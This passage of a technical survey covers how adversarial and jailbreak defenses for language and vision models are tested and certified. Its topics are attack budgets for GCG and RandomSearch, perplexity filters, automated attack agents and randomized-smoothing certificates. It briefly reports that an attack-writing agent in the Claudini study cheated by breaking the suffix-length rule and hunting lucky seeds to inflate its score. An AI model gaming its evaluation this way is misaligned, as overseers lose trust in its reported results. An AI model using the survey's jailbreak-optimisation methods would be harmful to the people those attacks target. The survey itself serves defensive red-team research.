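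When people attack a defense, the tester should record whether anyone succeeded, how many people tried, how skilled they were and how many hours they spent. The share of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers this much. More likely, different people took part in the two challenges, or some of them resubmitted an attack they already knew worked.

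Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers exactly which defenses are in place. They also suggest that researchers spend time attacking their own defense by hand, since they know it best, and release a version that outsiders can easily try.

### Ten copies cost ten times as much to attack

Scoring every GCG candidate on ten altered copies of the prompt raises the number of model runs per suffix from 256,000 (500 steps of 512 candidates) to 2.56 million. GCG needed 90 minutes per suffix in the SmoothLLM tests, so each suffix would now take 15 hours, or $30 at an assumed $2 an hour for a graphics card. A test with 200 requests would take 3,000 hours, which is 125 days on one card or about two weeks on ten.

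This is a lot of compute for a small research group but little for someone who badly wants one harmful answer. The attacker could also use much less by trying all 512 candidates on a single copy and then running only the best 16 on ten copies. That takes 672 runs per step and 336,000 in total, about 31% more than attacking the undefended model. The first round may discard some good candidates, so a tester should compare both versions of the attack on a few requests.

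If the longer attack succeeds as often as the original attack did without the defense, the copies only made the attack take longer. If its success rate levels off much lower, the copies may have made successful suffixes rarer.

### The dispute over computing limits

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computation, such as capping attacks at fewer than several thousand steps. They don't consider a defense more robust than an otherwise equal one just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

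Nasr and colleagues take the same position but make an exception for defenses that, like cryptography, would take an enormous amount of computation to break. A defense that a cluster of graphics cards can beat in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

Running ten copies adds little security by cryptographic standards. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it, so a tenfold increase in the attacker's work is equivalent to adding between three and four bits. A longer key adds almost no work for its owner, but a defender who runs ten copies needs ten model runs for every ordinary request, so the defender's compute grows as fast as the attacker's.

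Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue for the opposite approach, limiting how many times attackers may run the model. They consider any defense valuable if it greatly increases the number of runs an attack needs. Attacks like GCG already take 100,000 to a million times as much compute as attacks on image classifiers, so compute is a serious obstacle for a real attacker. Their experiments allowed 513,000 runs across two models.

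Jain and colleagues also doubt that white-box robustness matters much for a model with public weights. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its safety training, so they don't need a jailbreak. This is a good reason not to rely on preprocessing to protect a downloadable model. But white-box attacks matter for closed services too because, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can develop a suffix on an open model and then use it against a commercial one. The service can't count or block the runs on the attacker's own computer.

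A defense that holds only because attacking it takes too much compute can also fail quickly. Jain and colleagues gave DiffPure as an example of an unbroken defense, but mentioned signs that it might only be too computationally demanding to attack. That same year, Lee and Kim removed much of its measured robustness with a surrogate gradient that took less compute.

### When a higher cost does protect a service

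The case for counting cost is strongest when a service can identify users and ban them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer might measure this:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the danger in question.
2. Paid testers try to get answers to them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of answered requests against the hours spent getting around the safeguards.
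3. The developer doesn't actually ban the testers, since that would interrupt the test. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds hours to their total.
4. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how many hours to add.
5. The developer compares the resulting times with estimates of how long real attackers would be willing to keep trying.

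Suppose a tester gets a first harmful answer after six hours and would have lost three accounts by then. If each new account takes eight hours to obtain, the attack takes 30 hours in total. Most people who are just curious would give up before then, but a determined criminal might not.

Measuring the human effort needed to find a jailbreak has a weakness, because attackers can share what they find. The first person may need 30 hours, while the next can copy the prompt in a minute. A single jailbreak may also work on many requests, which lowers the effort per request. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release, watch for jailbreaks that people share or sell, and fix the safeguards before the estimated risk gets too high.

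Both sides of the dispute can be right, because they are judging different claims. A successful attack refutes a published method's claim of white-box robustness, no matter how much compute, how many queries or how much human effort the attack took. A company may claim that its service resists attackers with a stated amount of time and money, but it needs to retest that claim whenever attacks come to require less of either.

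### Limiting both computation and odd text

Boreiko and colleagues combine a measure of the attacker's computation with a limit on how unnatural the prompt may look. They first counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. For any eight tokens in a row, they then compute the perplexity

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

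where $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is the estimated probability that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. A jailbreak counts only if every stretch of eight tokens stays below a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. They measure computation in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which makes attacks comparable across different hardware.

This limit stopped nearly all the existing GCG and RandomSearch prompts. But when Boreiko and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutions that meet the limit, RandomSearch still succeeded 82% of the time on average and GCG 24%.

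Jain and colleagues were more optimistic about perplexity filters because GCG couldn't find prompts that both looked natural and jailbroke the model. Part of the difference is that their filters were stricter, flagging about one in ten harmless prompts. But they also tested only GCG, a weaker attack than RandomSearch.

One comparison separates cost from robustness especially clearly. Boreiko and colleagues ran RandomSearch on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests, using either their own filter or one that computes perplexity with Llama 2 itself:

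| Filter | Attack success rate | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 2's own perplexity | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Both filters lowered the success rate by the same amount, but attacking the second took about 4.5 times as much computation. A tester who stopped at 10¹⁷ operations would probably have ranked the second well above the first. Boreiko and colleagues think such a filter gives a false sense of security.

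Enforcing a limit on odd text also blocks some ordinary users' requests. The token-pair filter rejected 0.3% of plain requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. A company whose claim assumes this limit has to enforce it with a filter, and should report how many normal prompts the filter blocks in each language the company supports.

### Plotting success against budget

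A single success rate can't show whether a defense is strong or only expensive to attack. A curve of success against budget often can. With invented numbers, a test of two defenses might give these results:

| Model runs per request | No defense | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600 | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| 256,000 | 70% | 35% | 15% |
| 2.56 million | 90% | 70% | 18% |
| 25.6 million | 91% | 90% | 19% |

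The two defenses look equally good at the smallest budget. But defense A's column repeats the undefended results one row later, which means the attacker only needs ten times the budget to get the same results as with no defense. Defense B keeps the attack's success rate below 20% even when the budget grows a thousandfold.

If a curve is still rising at its last point, that point is a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. If the test of defense A had stopped at 2.56 million runs, it would have shown only that attacks succeed at least 70% of the time. Such a test is unfinished if the defense is claimed to hold against unlimited computation. If the claim states a budget, the tester can stop there, but testing one larger budget would show how soon the protection is likely to weaken.

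A flat curve also needs checking, because the attack may still improve. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning, the attacker got uniformly low scores at first. Midway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked, then improved quickly. A tester who stopped during the flat stretch would have wrongly concluded that the defense had stopped the attack. A curve may also level off because a built-in stopping rule ended the attack early. Before accepting a plateau, the tester should restart the attack several times and try a different kind of attack, as with random image defenses.

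Each point on the curve should show the best use of that budget. Suppose an attacker makes many random variants of a prompt, half of which work 20% of the time and half never. Trying one variant ten times succeeds at least once with probability 45%, while trying ten variants once each raises this to 65%, because repeated tries are wasted on a variant that never works.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that trying a new variant is always at least as good as repeating an old one when both take the same compute. But a new variant can take more, because the model has to process it before responding. In the paper's fitted example, the best number of responses per variant is about four if processing the variant takes as much compute as generating one response, and about nine if it takes four times as much. Attacking a randomized image defense involves a similar choice between more steps and more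 draws.

### AI agents that write the attacks

Adapting an attack to each new defense takes skilled people, and their time may cost more than the computation. AI agents can now do part of this work.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 51 published image defenses and asked them to attack each one until its accuracy fell below half its normal value. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11. It got 31 defenses running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, and built a working one-step attack on 13. Running the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

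At the first step, the agent sometimes rebuilt a randomized defense correctly but marked the result as a failure because its outputs didn't exactly match the original's. Fixing the random seed during this check would avoid the problem. In another case, the agent gave an operation that has no derivative an arbitrary gradient that was useless for finding attacks. These were early-2025 models, so the 11 breaks are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

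In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automate attacks on prompt-injection defenses. They argue that the study by Nasr and colleagues is hard to repeat or scale up because people often helped produce its attacks. AutoDojo uses a language model to guess the kind of defense from the results of earlier attempts and write a new attempt. The model receives only the success rate of each attempt and has a small query budget.

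On GPT-4o mini, static attacks never got past PIGuard, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 49% to 71% against the same filter, but on other models and with a search that had access to the filter's confidence scores. AutoDojo is therefore a useful first test that needs few resources, but a low success rate doesn't rule out a much better attack. Some defenses held up in these tests, including Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take.

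*Claudini* (2026) has agents improve the attack algorithm itself. An agent starts with more than 30 published methods, writes a new one, tests it under a fixed computing budget and repeats. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful content, the best published method succeeded on 19 of 40 new requests, while the best agent-written method succeeded on 32 with the same budget per attack. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the agents' methods reached a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning.

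The agents mostly recombined known ideas, but that was enough to raise the success rate at every budget. A success rate at a given budget therefore holds only for the algorithms the tester tried. The budget in these comparisons also leaves out the roughly 100 experiments it took to invent the algorithm. An attacker who downloads the finished code doesn't have to repeat them.

*Claudini* argues that every new defense should at least survive this kind of automated research. That is a reasonable standard for defenses with public code, though these experiments didn't include a random preprocessor. The agents also need supervision. After one ran out of real improvements, it began to cheat by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds, which raised its training score but didn't improve its attacks on new targets. Testers who use such an agent should enforce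 the budget in code the agent can't edit, and score the final attack on requests and random draws it has never seen.

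## What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no input change up to a certain size alters the output, sometimes with a small stated chance of error. A failed attack can't provide this guarantee, however long it runs, because a better attack might succeed. The best-known certification method, randomized smoothing, uses random noise and a vote, as do many of the broken defenses.

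### The proof behind randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classify many noisy copies and return the most common label. Suppose there are two labels, and the winner gets a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. The vote then stays the same for every change to the image whose ℓ2 norm is below

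$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The proof has four steps:

1. The noisy copies form a cloud centered on the image. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$ and leaves its shape alone.
2. The tester knows only that the winning label covers a share $p$ of the original cloud, so the proof considers the worst classifier that fits this fact.
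3. That classifier gives the winning label to everything behind a flat boundary. The boundary lies at right angles to the move, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image.
4. The move brings the center of the cloud closer to this boundary, and the winning share falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and 99% of noisy copies get the winning label, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. A change of length 1.0 could cut that share to 63% at worst, so the label would stay the same.

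A radius of 1.16 is small compared with the usual pixel budgets. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 color image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 12.2. An attacker limited to 1.16 could change only about 1,370 of the image's 150,528 values by 8/255.

### Why a better attack doesn't help

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or how the attacker searches. PixelDefend and BaRT looked strong because particular attacks failed, and attacks with better gradients removed much of that apparent strength. A better attack on a smoothed classifier still can't succeed within the certified radius, because the proof already covers every change there. The attacker has to go outside the radius or make the service's answer differ from the ideal vote's.

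The second option is possible in practice because a service can run only a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues let the classifier abstain when the vote is close, and they point out that an attacker can make it abstain often by pushing the winning share of the vote to just over half. The proof also requires fresh noise, so it doesn't cover the fixed-noise version that Lucas and colleagues tested.

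The theorem allows the classifier to be random, so it can cover a plain diffusion purifier. DiffPure's first stage adds Gaussian noise, apart from a rescaling, and the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the classifier in the proof. At DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting, the noise is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. If 99% of the noisy copies received the same label, the certified radius would be about 0.4. That is too small to cover a change of 8/255 in every value of these small images, which has length 1.74, so the evidence for DiffPure's robustness at 8/255 is still that attacks failed. The argument also requires a vote over many purified copies, and it does not apply to guided purifiers, because they use the submitted image again after adding the noise.

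### The cost in model runs and accuracy

Nobody can compute the winning share exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The table shows the best possible case, in which every copy gets the same label, for noise of 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius |
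|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Even if the model gave the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction, which needs no certificate, took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The larger cost is accuracy, even though the team trained its classifiers on noisy images. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certificate of at least the given radius:

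| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

### From labels to replies

A vision-language model's replies usually differ in wording, so a vote over the replies themselves would rarely produce a winner. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to label each reply harmful or harmless and takes the vote over those labels. The attacker may change the image but not the text prompt.

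Their theorem allows for mistakes by the judge. If the judge mislabels a share $\epsilon$ of replies and labels a share $q$ harmless, the true harmless share is $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. When $q$ is above one half, this is never less than $q$, so the tester can use $q$ without knowing $\epsilon$. But the formula holds only if the judge errs equally often in both directions. A judge that misses 30% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one would label 97% of replies harmless when only 95.7% were, and the certified radius would be too large.

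The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies. Near the edge of the radius, almost half of the replies could be harmful, so a service that answers from a single noisy copy gets much less protection than one that follows the vote. Jailbreak images can also lie far outside the radius. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 24.

### SmoothLLM's guarantee

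Robey and colleagues also give a guarantee for SmoothLLM, which votes over randomly altered copies of a prompt. They call a suffix $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change, and works whenever fewer do. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, then $N$ copies stop the attack with probability

$$\Pr[X\ge N/2],\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\alpha),$$

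where $X$ is the number of copies that fail to jailbreak the model.

Counting the ways the random changes can fall on the suffix gives $\alpha$. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With 10% of characters replaced and ten copies, the formula gives:

| Changes that break the suffix ($k$) | One copy stops the attack | The vote stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
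| 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 11 | 21% | 4% |

If a suffix can tolerate three more changed characters, the defense goes from almost certain to succeed to almost certain to fail. The formula is correct, but $k$ is a property of the attacker's suffix, so the defender has to assume a value for suffixes that nobody has written yet. In image smoothing, by contrast, the tester measures the winning share on the input to be certified, and the proof then covers every change within the radius. Even at $k=8$, the 99% applies to a single query, and an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

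### A guarantee fitted to known attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption by changing more and more characters in attack prompts. The success rate didn't drop to zero at any fixed number of changes. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, it followed the curve

$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013.$$

They therefore replace "always fails" with a probability. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if the attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on an altered copy of the prompt with at least $k$ changes in the suffix. The chance that one altered copy stops the attack is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the chance that $k$ or more changes land in the suffix.

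In the worked example, a company accepts $\varepsilon$ = 5%. The curve falls below 5% at six changes, so $k$ = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters replaced, one copy stops the attack at least 93% of the time, and a vote of ten copies stops it more than 99.9% of the time.

This is more realistic than the original assumption, but new attacks need not satisfy it. The curve describes suffixes made without accounting for the random changes, and an attacker who optimizes suffixes to survive those changes would try to produce a flatter curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume a non-adaptive attacker and say that the curve must be fitted separately for each pairing of model and attack. They found that prompts from PAIR, which work through their meaning, lost effectiveness more slowly than the suffixes did and kept a higher success rate after many changes.

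Even for known attacks, the average success rate does not show how success varies across suffixes. If 5% of suffixes work on every altered copy, adding votes will not stop them, so a tester should measure each suffix's success rate separately. The result is best read as a forecast for attacks similar to those in the sample.

### Certificates for changed tokens

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector without making assumptions about how fragile an attack is. Their certificate does not cover the chat model's replies. The defense randomly replaces or masks tokens, a text diffusion model repairs the result, and a language model prompted to act as the detector classifies the repaired text.

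Masking shows why text is harder to certify than images. Suppose the defense hides each token with probability $\beta$ and the attacker replaces $d$ tokens. A noisy copy of the original can match a noisy copy of the altered prompt only if the defense hides all $d$ of those positions, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. If the detector flags a share $p$ of the original's copies, the guaranteed share after the attack is only

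$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

At $\beta$ = 10% and two changed tokens, this is at most 1%, even if the detector flagged every copy of the original. Requiring a majority of copies to be flagged would therefore rule out a certificate for even one changed token. Chen and colleagues instead treat a request as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its copies. Because so few flagged copies are enough to block a request, they wrote the detector's prompt to avoid false alarms on ordinary requests.

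With random token replacement, the average certificate for GPT-4o covers 2.02 changed tokens. The study's abstract also reports a certificate covering 6.41 suffix tokens for GPT-4o, but its detailed results give that figure for Llama 3 8B.

The first figure is close to the highest possible, because the detector should change its answer when a word swap, such as "bomb" to "cake", makes a request harmless. Chen and colleagues counted such keywords and put the ceiling for these short requests at 2.12 tokens.

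The low threshold makes the certificate hard to use. If an attack reduced the share of flagged copies to just above 0.0046%, the certificate would still hold, but a service would have to check about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged.

Real attacks also far exceed these limits. GCG usually tunes 20 suffix tokens, about three times the certified length. PAIR and human attackers can rewrite the whole request as a story or a role-play, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't cover such prompts. The certificates for changed tokens don't cover insertions or deletions either. One extra word at the beginning shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison may count almost the whole prompt as changed.

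A defense can even raise the success rate of an attack that its certificate doesn't cover. In static tests on Vicuna, Chen and colleagues tried ICA, an attack that puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the attacker's own request. It succeeded 34% of the time with no defense and 84% of the time with random replacement and repair. They suspect that the repair step reworded the requests in a less obvious way.

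### Changing the image and the text together

Separate certificates for image and text changes don't guarantee robustness when an attacker changes both. An image change alone might cut the winning answer's share of the vote from 99% to 60%, and a text change alone might do the same. The answer would still win in each case, but it might lose if the attacker made both changes.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate for image and text changes. They tested it on a safety filter for memes whose picture and caption are each harmless alone but hateful together. On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 with one added suffix token. The average text limit was 3.07 tokens for added suffixes and 0.33 tokens for changes anywhere in the text.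 With five or more suffix tokens, almost nothing could be certified. Each input took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics card.

They also ran an adaptive attack within the certified limits, and it didn't violate the certificate. But the certificate uses the same tiny threshold as the text study, so it would have failed only if the filter's "safe" rate under attack had exceeded 99.995%. The actual rate was about 74%, so a filter that checked a single noisy copy would miss most of these attacks while its certificate remained valid.

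### Reading a certificate

A reader can check any certificate by asking which input changes it covers, which property of the output it protects, what it assumes, and how likely it is to be wrong.

| Certificate | Changes covered | Property protected | Main assumption | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Image changes within an ℓ2 radius | The winning label | Vote with fresh Gaussian noise | At most 0.1% per image |
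| Seferis and colleagues | The same, with fixed text | The majority verdict on replies | Judge errs equally both ways, less than half the time | Set by the tester |
| Robey and colleagues | A suffix that $k$ changes break | No jailbreak on one query | The value of $k$ | 1% per query in the example with $k=8$ |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Suffixes like those tested | No jailbreak on one query | The fitted curve holds for each new suffix | Under 0.1% per query in the worked case, if the fit holds |
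| Chen and colleagues | A few replaced tokens or a short suffix | Flagged share above a tiny threshold | Service can measure that share | 1% |
| Delattre and colleagues | A small image change plus a few tokens | The same | The same | 1% |

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate measures the distance to an input with a different label, and the current label may be wrong. An attacker can submit an image that already fools the classifier, and that image can get a certificate too. A classifier that gives every image the same label has an unlimited certified radius.

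The same thing happens with text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the certified suffix length became infinite when the defense replaced every suffix token, because the detector then ignored the suffix. The detector would still flag a request for bomb instructions if the suffix were "Do not answer this."

The chance of error applies to each input separately, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows with the size of the test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, each with at most a 0.1% chance of error. If every certificate had the full 0.1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 39%.
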